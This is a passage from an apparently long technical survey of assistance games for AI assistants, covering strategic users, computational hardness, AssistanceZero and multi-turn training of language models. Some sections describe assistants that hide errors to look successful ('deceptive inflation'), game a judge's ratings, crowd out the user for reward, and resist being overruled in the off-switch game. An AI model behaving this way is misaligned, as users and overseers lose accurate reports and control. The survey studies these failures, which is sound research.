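With a gap of half a degree, the three messages might be "cool", "medium" and "warm", and the assistant would respond with about 18.7, 21 and 25.3 degrees. A user who should get 22.5 degrees under the rules would prefer 23. Saying "medium" would leave the room 2 degrees too cold and saying "warm" would make it 2.3 degrees too hot, so the user truthfully says "medium". A richer language wouldn't help, because the assistant would have no reason to believe a user who stated a temperature to three decimal places.

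Both sides lose from this. If the user could commit to honesty, the assistant would always hit its target and the user would always be half a degree too cold. With three messages, the assistant typically misses its target by about 1.3 degrees and the user's ideal by about 1.4 (both root-mean-square errors). Both errors are larger than the half-degree difference between what the two want.

The bound applies to a single message that nobody can check and that does not itself affect the sender's payoff, when both players know b. Messages that directly lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to something can convey more. People also tend to reveal more than such theories predict, as in the cheap-talk experiments mentioned earlier. The bound is therefore better treated as a warning about users who have learned how an assistant responds than as a forecast of how most people talk.

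### Claims that unlock something

Developers often set rules that depend on facts only the user knows. Suppose a developer allows detailed advice about drug doses only for pharmacists, who make up 5% of users. If everyone wants the advice and anyone can claim to be a pharmacist, everyone will, and the probability that the claim is true will stay at 5%. The developer can give its own instructions strict priority over the user's, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* discusses. The assistant then knows which instructions to follow when they conflict, but it still can't tell whether the user is a pharmacist.

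The chatbot Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is a real case in which users' interests diverged from the developer's. Tay learned to converse from the tweets it received, and in less than 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that Microsoft wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, whereas its users mainly wanted to be entertained. The users also differed among themselves, and the pranksters had disproportionate influence because their messages were extreme and numerous.

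### Several users with one assistant

Fickinger and colleagues model such situations as multi-principal assistance games, in which one assistant serves several users with different rewards. The assistant tries to maximise some combination of these rewards, usually their sum, while each user tries to maximise their own. The game is therefore no longer fully cooperative, even if the assistant is perfectly fair.

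Suppose three flatmates share a heating assistant that sets the temperature to the average of their requests. Two want 20 degrees and one wants 23, so honest requests give 21. The third flatmate can ask for 3 × 23 − 20 − 20 = 29 degrees, which brings the average to 23.

Fickinger and colleagues show that a common method of learning from demonstrations has the same weakness. The method looks for the single reward function that makes everyone's behaviour most probable, which amounts to matching the average of what they demonstrate. A user who knows what the others will do can find the best way to exaggerate in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the problem grows. Some researchers had hoped that such manipulation would be too hard to compute. Whether it helps the user depends on what the other users want. In an earlier paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues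 (2020) simulated a user who did best by acting honestly when the other person had similar tastes, but by misleading the assistant when the other person cared about something else.

Changing how the assistant combines requests can't solve the problem in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that a method that never rewards strategic behaviour must either let one person decide, only ever choose between two outcomes, or pick at random among methods of these kinds. Exceptions exist when people's preferences have a simple form. If each flatmate prefers temperatures closer to their favourite, the assistant can use the median request, 20 degrees, which the third flatmate can't raise by asking for more. But the median ignores how strongly that flatmate feels, and Fickinger and colleagues note that preferences in real tasks are often less simple.

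Their own solution relies on users experiencing the outcomes they demonstrate. Suppose three people vote among three options. One person values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for that person's second and third choices, respectively. If the first person votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, which the assistant breaks at random, for an average value of 0.33. Voting for the second choice guarantees 0.4, so lying is better. Now suppose each person also receives the option they voted for, and that this counts as much as the assistant's later decision. Voting honestly is then better, with a total value of 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, compared with 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for lying.

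In this kind of vote, making the choice count for the voter reduces the share of possible preferences that could give someone a reason to lie from one-third to one-ninth. If the demonstration matters enough compared with what the assistant does later, nobody has a reason to lie. For a single choice with whole-number rewards from 0 to M, the demonstration has to count more than M times as much as the assistant's later behavior, because a lie then loses more than M points and gains at most M.

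This is a problem for assistants that learn from conversation. Speech makes it easier for a user to state a wish because speaking doesn't have to produce any reward itself, but for the same reason the user loses no reward by saying something false. Actions, however, can leave out information that the assistant needs. Suppose one user values options A, B and C at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The best compromise is B, with a total of 0.8, but an assistant that sees each user choose their favourite learns only about A and C. The users could tell the assistant that B would be almost as good, if they had no reason to hide it.

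### What the remedies cost

A richer user model doesn't always help with these problems. Milli and Dragan gave their pragmatic assistant a model that mixed literal and teaching behaviour. The mixture predicted people's actions far better than either model alone, but the assistant's inferences didn't improve. They also proved that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring the person's objective.

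Their proof uses a small artificial data set, which we can recast as nine guests. Three want plain tea, and two of them say "black tea" while the third says "tea". Six want milk, and four of them say "tea with milk" while two say "tea". With a prior that treats plain tea and milk as equally common, a model that predicts these frequencies exactly gives them equal probability after "tea". With the same prior, a less accurate model, which predicts that most guests who want milk will say just "tea", gives milk a probability of two-thirds. That is correct, since two of the three guests who said "tea" wanted milk. The less accurate model infers intent better only because its error cancels the error in the prior, which ignores that twice as many guests want milk. With the right prior, the accurate model infers intent better. The example is therefore a reason to check the intents a user model infers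 as well as the behaviour it predicts, but not a reason to prefer crude models.

The assistant can also learn how reliable each user is. Suppose it initially thinks a guest is equally likely to be careless or careful, as defined above. When the guest says "tea", the assistant gives plain tea a probability of 78%. It also raises its probability that the guest is careless from 50% to 59%, because careless guests say "tea" more often. If the guest then complains that there is no milk, the probability of carelessness rises to 89%. The next time the guest says "tea", the assistant gives plain tea a probability of only 69%, so one complaint has removed most of its overconfidence. However, this works only if users report mistakes, and a user with something to gain can complain strategically.

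Assuming that the user is unreliable is also risky. In the off-switch game, an assistant that is confident about what the user wants and considers them irrational has less reason to let them overrule it. The assistant may also be wrong that the user is irrational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* shows that people who have to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions, and so look irrational. If a user picks a seaside holiday on Monday and a mountain holiday on Tuesday, the assistant could conclude that they make mistakes, when they have no settled preference. Letting users answer "I can't choose" would avoid this, but the assistant would then have to work with incomplete preferences.

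Finally, an assistant can compare what users say with what they do. If the flatmate who asked for 29 degrees opens a window whenever the room reaches 24, the assistant has good evidence that the request was exaggerated. CLIPS already combines evidence from words and actions, although it assumes that both come from a cooperative user. The comparison takes time, requires the assistant to watch what people do, and doesn't help with a wish that the user has had no chance to act on. A user who knows about it can also keep the window shut for a few days, and will do so if they care more about a warmer winter than about avoiding a few uncomfortable evenings.

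## How hard the game is to solve, and what makes it manageable

The examples so far were small enough to solve by hand. In the File Deletion Game without messages, the user has 4 deterministic policies and the assistant has 9, so there are only 36 pairs to check. Games with realistic numbers of messages and intents have far too many pairs to check, and for some kinds of assistance game no algorithm can be fast in every case. Designers of practical assistants therefore solve an easier problem and accept some loss in solution quality.

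### Which versions of the game are hard

The hardest version of the game lasts many steps and gives both players private observations. Emmons and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to a decentralized POMDP, in which teammates with different views of the world each choose their own actions. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding an optimal pair of policies for such problems is NEXP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size).

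The game is hard to solve because a policy must cover so many histories. Suppose that at each of ten steps, a player receives one of two observations and then chooses one of two actions. There are 2,046 possible sequences of one to ten observations, so this player has 2<sup>2046</sup>, or about 10<sup>616</sup>, deterministic policies. The value of each policy also depends on the other player's policy.

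Shortening the game to one step makes it easier to solve, but it can still be hard. Garber and colleagues prove that finding an optimal pair of policies is NP-hard in the off-switch game when each player has private information. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it.

The proof builds a known hard problem into the game, that of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The user and the assistant each privately see one of the network's n points, chosen at random. If the assistant acts, the payoff is n² when the two points are linked, −n⁴ when they are the same point, and zero otherwise. The large loss makes it too risky for the assistant to act without waiting for the user. It also means that the points on which the assistant waits cannot overlap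 with those on which the user gives permission. The expected payoff is then the number of links between these two sets.

If the network is a square, the assistant can wait when it sees either of two opposite corners, and the user can give permission on the other two. The action then goes ahead in 4 of the 16 equally likely cases and earns 16 points each time, so the average is 4, the number of sides. Solving the game is easy for a square, but a fast method for solving every such game would also solve the puzzle for every network.

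Calculating the user's choices and the assistant's best response takes only polynomial time if the user decides solely from their own observations and infers nothing from the assistant's behaviour. In the File Deletion Game, this restriction does not make the result worse, because the user makes the same choices as in the optimal pair.

A user who ignores the assistant's behavior does lose points in another of Garber and colleagues' games, which we can recast with coins. Each player sees one coin, and the action earns 2 points if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. This user always gives permission because the action earns 0.5 points on average, which is therefore the pair's average score. The optimal pair averages 0.75. The assistant acts at once if its coin is heads and waits for permission if it is tails, and the user gives permission only if their own coin is heads. Garber and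 colleagues defend assuming the simpler user partly by citing evidence that people who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason only one or two steps about each other.

Talking can make the game easier to solve as well as raise the payoff. If the user tells the assistant everything they have seen, the assistant only has to work out whether the action is worthwhile for each combination of observations. In the coin game, the user says "heads" or "tails" and the pair earns 1. This works because both players already know what the messages mean. When they have to choose the meanings themselves, extra messages make the search larger.

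### What language does to CIRL

CIRL avoids the NEXP-hard problem because the user sees everything and only the assistant lacks information. As the first section explained, it reduces to a POMDP in which an imaginary coordinator instructs both players. The coordinator doesn't know the user's intent, so it has to give the user a complete rule that assigns an action to every intent. It also chooses an action for the assistant. The number of combined actions is therefore

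$$|\mathcal{A}_U|^{|\Theta|} \times |\mathcal{A}_A|$$

In the kitchen, with two vegetables and two dishes, there are four rules for the user: always chop carrots, always peel potatoes, or use one vegetable for each dish in either of two ways. The assistant's two actions bring the total to eight. The first factor grows very quickly when the user can choose among messages:

| Messages | Intents | Rules for the user |
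|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10<sup>60</sup> |
| 1,000 | 40 | 10<sup>120</sup> |

Most of these rules are absurd. Under one, for example, a user who wants soup asks for salad and a user who wants salad asks for the time. A general POMDP algorithm has no built-in means of excluding such rules, so it has to search through all of them.

Malik and colleagues found a way to leave out this factor without losing the optimal solution. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the game and evaluates plans for the assistant. A plan σ states what the assistant does now and which plan it will follow after each possible user action. Once the plan is given, a user who knows the intent can simply calculate which action leads to the best result. The algorithm makes this calculation for each intent instead of searching through complete rules:

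$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a_U} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_U, a_A)\, \alpha_{\sigma(a_U)}(s')$$

Here the state s includes the user's intent, α<sub>σ</sub>(s) is the value of plan σ in state s, and σ(a<sub>U</sub>) is the plan that follows user action a<sub>U</sub>.

Suppose the kitchen robot plans to boil stock if the user peels potatoes and mix dressing if the user chops carrots. A user who wants soup earns 3 points by peeling potatoes and 1 by chopping carrots, so this user peels potatoes. A user who wants salad earns 3 by chopping carrots and nothing by peeling potatoes, so this user chops carrots. The algorithm finds that the plan is worth 3 with four calculations, one for each pair of intent and action. With 1,000 messages and 20 intents, it needs 20,000 calculations for each plan and visible state, instead of checking 10<sup>60</sup> rules.

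The method assumes that the user sees the whole state, knows the assistant's plan and takes it into account. The user doesn't have to be perfect, because Malik and colleagues can replace the maximum with an average over a Boltzmann user's choices, or over any other behaviour that depends on the expected rewards. But the method doesn't cover games in which the assistant has private information, and it can work less well when its assumptions about the user are wrong. In simulated cooking with four recipes, user-robot pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the user took the robot's plan into account, even if the user was noisy. When the user acted as if alone, the success rate fell to about 70% for a rational user and 40% for a noisy one.

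The new method was much faster in their tests. With two ingredients, the standard method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and ran out of memory with four. The new method took 0.11 seconds for three recipes and 0.31 for six. With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new method took five seconds.

Adding ingredients slowed both methods much more than adding recipes did, probably because the assistant's plan still needs a continuation for every user action. This is a problem for language, because ingredients are the user's actions and so play the role of messages. If the assistant has two possible replies to each of 1,000 messages, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> ways to assign replies to messages, even after the 10<sup>60</sup> rules for the user are eliminated. An approximate version that samples possible futures handled seven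 ingredients, still far fewer than the number of words in a vocabulary.

### How many messages agreement takes

A pair of policies may also be impractical because it needs too much conversation. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how many messages people and AI systems need before they agree. In the simplest case, a user and an assistant each estimate one quantity, such as the expected reward of a plan. They take turns stating their estimates and revise them after each message. They count as agreeing when, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates differ by at most ε.

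If the two start with the same prior, an earlier result by Aaronson guarantees agreement after on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages, however many possible states the task has. Nayebi drops the shared prior and proves a bound on the order of

$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

where D is the number of possible states. As long as the players disagree, their messages keep ruling out states for at least one of them. After a number of messages proportional to D, they can construct a shared prior, and the rest of the conversation proceeds much as in Aaronson's case.

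If ε and δ are both 0.1, the shared-prior bound is 1,000 messages, ignoring constant factors. Without a shared prior, the second term is 10,000, but D can be much larger, since a task described by 40 yes-or-no features has 2<sup>40</sup> states, about a trillion. Nayebi concludes that agreement can be impractical in realistic tasks even for players with unlimited computing power. For players with limited computing power and noisy messages, the time within which agreement is guaranteed grows exponentially with the number of states.

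These are upper bounds, however, so they show that a particular procedure is certain to finish in time, not that every conversation must take that long. Nayebi's lower bound for one user, one assistant and one task is only

$$\log_2 \frac{1-\delta}{2\varepsilon}$$

bits, which rounds up to 3 bits in this example. It doesn't depend on D. For M tasks and N participants it grows in proportion to MN², so the stronger warning concerns systems that must reach agreement on very many separate tasks or among very many participants.

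CIRL falls on the easier side of this comparison, because its definition gives both players the same prior. Its user can also do better than exchange estimates, since a user with one of 20 intents can name it in 5 bits if the two players have agreed on a code. A real user and a language model may not share a prior, and they have to rely on English instead of a code. The user can easily send a short message, but the assistant still has to interpret it and decide what to do.

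### Choosing the user model in advance

CLIPS and REVOIR make the game manageable by fixing the user model, so only the assistant's best response has to be found. In a one-round game, this takes much less computation. For example, if there are 1,000 possible messages, 20 possible intents and 50 possible actions, the assistant doesn't need to compare complete policies, which specify an action for every message. It can wait for the user's message, update the probabilities of the intents, and calculate the expected reward of each action. This takes 1,000 reward calculations, one for each combination of intent and action.

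Longer games remain difficult to solve because the assistant must consider what the user might say later. Two more user messages allow a million possible continuations for each choice of the assistant's actions. General POMDPs are also intractable, so practical systems simplify the calculation, for example by looking only one question ahead and tracking a few interpretations.

Malik and colleagues instead simulate a user who changes behaviour when the assistant's plan changes. With a fixed user, the assistant can't discover a better convention, such as using potatoes to mean soup, but the designer can use any model that predicts people well, including one learned from data. The assistant's performance depends heavily on that model, as the Minecraft experiments below show.

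### Reducing sentences to nine symbols

Another approach uses natural language in the conversation but not in the planning. Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024), in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, did this for a version of the board game Gnomes at Night. A person and a program take turns moving one piece through a 9 × 9 maze towards a treasure. Each player sees different walls, and only one of them can see the treasure. This is not a pure assistance game because the program also has private information, but in three of the five rounds only the person knows the goal.

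The program uses GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted with six examples, to translate each message into one of nine symbols, which the researchers call flags. Five flags stand for moves (right, up, left, down and staying put). The other four mark an acceptance, a refusal, a question or the absence of a message. The planner therefore has to handle only nine possible inputs, rather than every sentence a person could write.

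The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones. It runs 100 trials for each decision. At first it assumes the person can move in any direction. When the person refuses a suggestion, it records that move as blocked in that square and stops considering it. If several of its own moves look equally good, it chooses the one the person asked for. It then suggests the person's next move, in a sentence such as "Can you move right?"

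Chen and colleagues recruited 150 participants, who played with another person, this program, or a version of it that couldn't communicate. Participants took fewer turns with the communicating program than with the silent version in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Pairs of people were still more efficient.

Using flags also made the language model's task easier. On conversations between people, the model identified the intended flag 74% of the time and predicted the next move 53% of the time. This gap is partly due to a difference between the tasks, since a player may understand a request and still do something else. A newer model would probably interpret the messages more accurately, but it could not recover information that the flags omit.

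In one of the six examples in the model's instructions, the message asks the program to go right and then down, but the correct flag is "right", so the second step is lost. This didn't matter much in the first four rounds. In the fifth, a long wall blocked every direct path to the treasure, so the players needed a plan several moves long. The talking program did slightly worse than the silent one in that round, and pairs of people did much better than either. The talking program also recorded some walls that didn't exist, perhaps because people made mistakes or because it misread their messages. A misread refusal does lasting harm because the planner keeps treating the move as blocked.

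Small sets of symbols are not always so limiting. Nayebi proves that the upper bound on the number of messages stays the same if players report only whether their estimate is high, medium or low compared with a public reference. But those players can exchange as many messages as they need. In the maze, the person can usually send only a few before the next moves, so each symbol has to convey more of the plan. Chen and colleagues suggest richer flags as a next step, though every addition gives the planner more possibilities to search.

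### Predicting the goal and planning with the prediction

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft system of Laidlaw and colleagues, keeps a very large set of goals and learns to predict which one the user has in mind. The user and the assistant build a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and only the user can see the plan. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

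Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. It lets the assistant act and then makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When the plan was hidden, the results with a simulated user were poor:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | User's building actions |
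|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 |
| The same, with extra training to place the right type of block | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |

Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy a signal. It depended on the user's actions as well as the assistant's, and a sensible guess about the house could still lose a point. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so the easiest thing to learn from the reward was to build almost nothing. PPO had to use this signal to learn both what the user wanted and how to help.

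Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks reduced the noise, but it meant that the assistant and the user no longer shared the same reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant may have an incentive to stop the user from building so that it can place the blocks itself. The shared reward gives it no such incentive, because a correct block is worth the same whoever places it.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero has access to the rules and the whole board, but an assistant has to infer the user's goal and next action. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs, or heads. As in AlphaZero, one head suggests actions for the assistant and another estimates the reward still to come. The two new heads predict the user's goal and next action. All four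 take the history of the game into account.

The search repeatedly simulates what might happen next. At each step after a history h, it picks the assistant action with the highest value of

$$Q(h, a_A) + c\,\pi(a_A \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a} N(h, a)}}{1 + N(h, a_A)}$$

Q is the average result of the action so far, π is the probability the network gives it, N is the number of times the search has tried an action, and c controls how much the search explores. The second term favours actions that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried.

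The search then draws a user action from the network's prediction, works out the new state of the building and estimates the reward by averaging over possible goals:

$$\hat{R}(h, a_U, a_A) = \sum_{\theta} \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')\, R(s, a_U, a_A; \theta)$$

Here h′ is the history after the two new actions. When the search reaches a situation it hasn't explored, it uses the network's estimate of future reward and carries the result back to the earlier steps. Because the new history includes the simulated user action, the search can account for what the assistant would learn from that action, whereas CLIPS plans as if it will learn nothing more.

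The network predicts the type of block at each location separately, which avoids adding up 10<sup>400</sup> terms, something no computer could do. With ten types, including air, this takes 11,000 probabilities. If the assistant is 80% sure that a block of earth should be removed, removing it earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, whatever the rest of the house looks like.

These separate predictions discard information. If the door is equally likely to be on the left or the right, they give each side a 50% chance but don't show that the house has only one door. The lost information doesn't affect the expected reward of a single placement, because the score adds up block by block. The huge number of goals is therefore manageable largely because both the houses and the reward break down into small parts.

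### Training the four heads

AssistanceZero learns from simulated building sessions. After each batch, training reduces a weighted sum of five errors:

| Prediction | Compared with | Measure of error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's action | The choices of the tree search | KL divergence | 1 |
| Future reward | The reward that followed | Squared error | 0.01 |
| The goal | The actual house | Negative log-likelihood | 3 |
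| The goal | The prediction made when the session took place | KL divergence | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| The user's action | What the simulated user did | Negative log-likelihood | 1 |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Negative log-likelihood is high when the network gave a low probability to what turned out to be true. The goal and user-action heads therefore get a direct training signal after every session, even if the assistant's own actions earned no reward. The training program has access to the plan of the house, although the assistant doesn't.

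The fourth error keeps the network from fitting its predictions too closely to the houses it has seen most recently. Without it, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18% in a smaller test. When the network's memory was removed, the assistant contributed nothing useful, as we would expect in a game where earlier actions are clues to the goal.

The search mattered mainly during training. The trained assistant built 27% of the house whether it searched before each action or just followed the network's suggestions, so AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the game.

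### Which simulated user to train with

Training the assistant also requires a user simulator, a program that plays the user. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned to maximise reward, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of people, and three combined imitation with tree search, a method called piKL. The recordings came from 18 sessions with five people, and half of the sessions included a human assistant.

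The table shows one version of each kind that used recordings. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a simulator predicts people's actions, so lower is better.

| User simulator | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
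| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising simulators built too fast and predicted people's actions badly. The PPO simulator approximates a noisily rational user, so this is evidence against that model of users in this game. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but small errors accumulated and it finished too little of the house. Adding search made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building pace close to that of real people.

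Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight simulators and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising simulators did worst, and those trained with piKL did best overall. A simulator with memory also predicted people better than one that used only the current state. The usual simplification that the user's policy depends only on the state and θ therefore left out information that helps predict how people build.

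### Results with simulated and real users

For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero with the piKL simulator in the table. They compared it with an assistant that predicted the user's next actions, much as a code-completion tool does, and with one that they then trained to imitate a human expert assistant. The simulated user worked on 1,000 houses, and 16 people rated three of the assistants from 1 to 5 for helpfulness:

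| Assistant | Simulated user's building actions | Share built by the assistant | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Predicts the user's actions | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated user 66 actions, or 27%, and the pair finished slightly more of the house. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than they did alone. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

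Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then once under each of four conditions, including building alone. The order varied, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. This design makes the comparison fairer, but 16 people are too few for a precise estimate of how much AssistanceZero helps, and the rating of 4.0 comes from a single expert.

Imitation did poorly partly because it had only nine sessions with a human assistant to copy, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings. AssistanceZero could practise for about 8 million simulated steps, which is an advantage of having a game and a user simulator. The result doesn't show how imitation would do with thousands of expert examples. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test a full version of RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to single building actions.

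The game has no messages, so users in these experiments, including the people in the recorded sessions, could communicate with the assistant only by building. AssistanceZero is good evidence that designers can handle an enormous set of goals, but it doesn't show that they can handle language. Laidlaw and colleagues do propose a version for language models.

Several features that helped in Minecraft would be missing in conversation. The network can assign a probability to each of the 20,000 or so building actions, but it can't list every sentence a user might write. A house with one wrong block still scores nearly as well as a perfect one, while one wrong line can make a whole computer program useless, so the assistant couldn't always judge its work piece by piece. But a single sentence could convey much more than a single building action. A request for "the same as last time, but with a flat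 roof" might determine hundreds of blocks, provided that the assistant remembered the last house and understood which parts of it the new roof would change.

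## Training and testing language-model assistants on the game

AssistanceZero learned to help by practising with a simulated user, and its score depended on a house plan it couldn't see. Laidlaw and colleagues also propose a similar way to train language models. Other researchers have since tried most parts of the proposal, although few call the result an assistance game.

### The recipe

In the proposed game, the user and the assistant take turns sending messages until the user ends the conversation, and the state is the transcript so far. The hidden intent θ is a written description of a task, taken from a large collection of things people might want done. A language model given this description plays the user, perhaps after extra training on real chats. When the conversation ends, another language model, also given the task, judges whether the assistant completed it. For a coding assistant,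 θ could instead be a set of tests that the finished program must pass, and the user might know only some of them.

The user simulator stays fixed, so training searches for the assistant's best response to it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define almost the same game, but REVOIR computes its next move during the conversation instead of learning a policy in advance.

Training on whole conversations should teach an assistant to ask useful questions. In the price-list example, asking about the currency gets a higher reward on average than guessing if the user can answer easily, and an assistant can learn this by practising on many such conversations. In RLHF for language models, raters usually compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. A rater who compares a converted price list with the question "Which dollars?" sees the finished work in only one of the conversations,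 because the benefit of the question comes in a later message.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give an example in which the user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the assistant gave complete code that also changed the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. In another, the assistant first asked about such choices. A language model rated the code as more helpful. When Wu and colleagues simulated the next few turns and scored the resulting conversations, the question scored much higher because it led to a correct program.

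### Looking successful

The recipe should also reduce the assistant's incentive to merely look successful. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show how RLHF creates that incentive when raters see only part of what happened. Training then maximises how good the assistant's behaviour looks to the raters, which can differ from how good it is.

Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a working installation is worth 1, a failed one is worth −1, leaving the computer alone is worth 0, and 40% of attempts work. A rater who sees neither a success nor an error can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failure. If the rater considers the first 90% likely and the second 10%, they will give silence an expected value of −0.1.

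| What the assistant does | How good it looks to the rater | What it is really worth |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | −0.1 | 0 |
| Tries, and shows any error | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0.34 | −0.2 |

Leaving the computer alone is the best choice, but RLHF would train the assistant to try the installation and hide any error. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also define overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real value to make a better impression. They prove that if raters' observations contain no randomness and RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly optimal, the policy shows at least one of these faults.

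To solve this problem, a judge has to know the outcome as well as the user's intent. The rater in the example knows that the user wants the software, but not whether the installation worked. The message "Installation complete" could also fool a judge that reads only the transcript. A judge can learn the outcome by running hidden tests on the finished program, which gives a coding assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice.

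Better-informed raters would improve RLHF too. Lang and colleagues describe RLHF as a special case of an assistance problem, in which people act only by stating preferences. They find that a method that correctly models what raters believe can sometimes recover the true value of the assistant's behaviour, but in other cases the feedback is consistent with several possible values. The recipe's advantage over RLHF on deception therefore depends on how much its judge can check.

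### The judge and the simulator as targets

Even a well-informed judge scores only what its instructions describe, and an assistant trained on those scores will learn to exploit any gap between the instructions and what the user wants. The gap can be large. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models that used software tools to answer a simulated user's requests. A language model judged whether each request succeeded, and also rated each conversation's quality for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini ranked first for quality but second-last for successful requests. It made the fewest tool calls, which raised its efficiency rating whether or not the user got the right answer. An assistant trained on the quality ratings could learn to write coherent answers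 that don't help the user.

A numerical reward can also be misleading. Dai and colleagues score an assistant by how high it ranks the user's real task among 15 candidates, minus a small penalty for each turn. In their shopping tests, GPT-5.4 scored 0.71 and Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.59, although GPT-5.4 ranked the right product first only about half as often (13% against 24%). An assistant gets almost the full reward for ranking the right product near the top, and GPT-5.4 also took fewer turns. A user who wanted one exact product might well prefer Qwen3.5-397B.

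The user simulator can distort training too. If simulated users always name the right currency when asked but real users sometimes make mistakes, the assistant will learn to overvalue the question and ask it too often.

### From copied questions to whole conversations

*Assistance with large language models* (2022) was an early attempt to apply the assistance game to language models. In its version of the game, the user asks a question and the assistant may ask for clarification before answering. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer clear questions directly, and to ask about vague ones and use the reply. The model answered more accurately than a baseline that couldn't ask. The setup fits the assistance game because the assistant doesn't know at first what the user means, but the model was trained by imitation. It learned to ask where its examples did, without weighing how useful the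 user's reply would be against the trouble of giving it.

STaR-GATE, by Andukuri and colleagues (2024), also fine-tuned a language model to ask clarifying questions. Wu and colleagues argue that such methods focus on questions and don't extend to other ways of working with a user, such as offering a suggestion.

Later projects reward the assistant for what happens over a whole conversation. They include CollabLLM, *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026).

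| | What the assistant can't see | Who plays the user | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The article, program or solution the user is after | GPT-4o-mini | A close match with that goal and an engaging conversation, minus a charge for length |
| Berant and colleagues | Which meaning of a question the user intends | Gemma 2 9B | An accurate answer, minus charges for questions and words |
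| Kim and colleagues | A tree of wishes, most of which the user hasn't discovered yet | Gemini 3 Flash | Each wish the user discovers, minus a charge for long replies |
| Suh and colleagues | A summary of what a real user wanted | Qwen2.5-14B, either prompted or fine-tuned | High marks from two language models that can read the summary |

CollabLLM scores a message m by simulating how the conversation might continue and averaging the reward R of the results:

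$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{conversation so far},\, m,\, \text{simulated continuation};\ \theta)\big]$$

This estimates the same quantity as Q in the earlier formulas, the total reward to expect after an action. Simulating conversations to the end is expensive, and Wu and colleagues found that looking two turns ahead was a good compromise. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in four ways. The table shows the version that scored highest for engagement:

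| | Ordinary model | Told to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the target article (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement score, writing articles | 46 | 62 | 92 |

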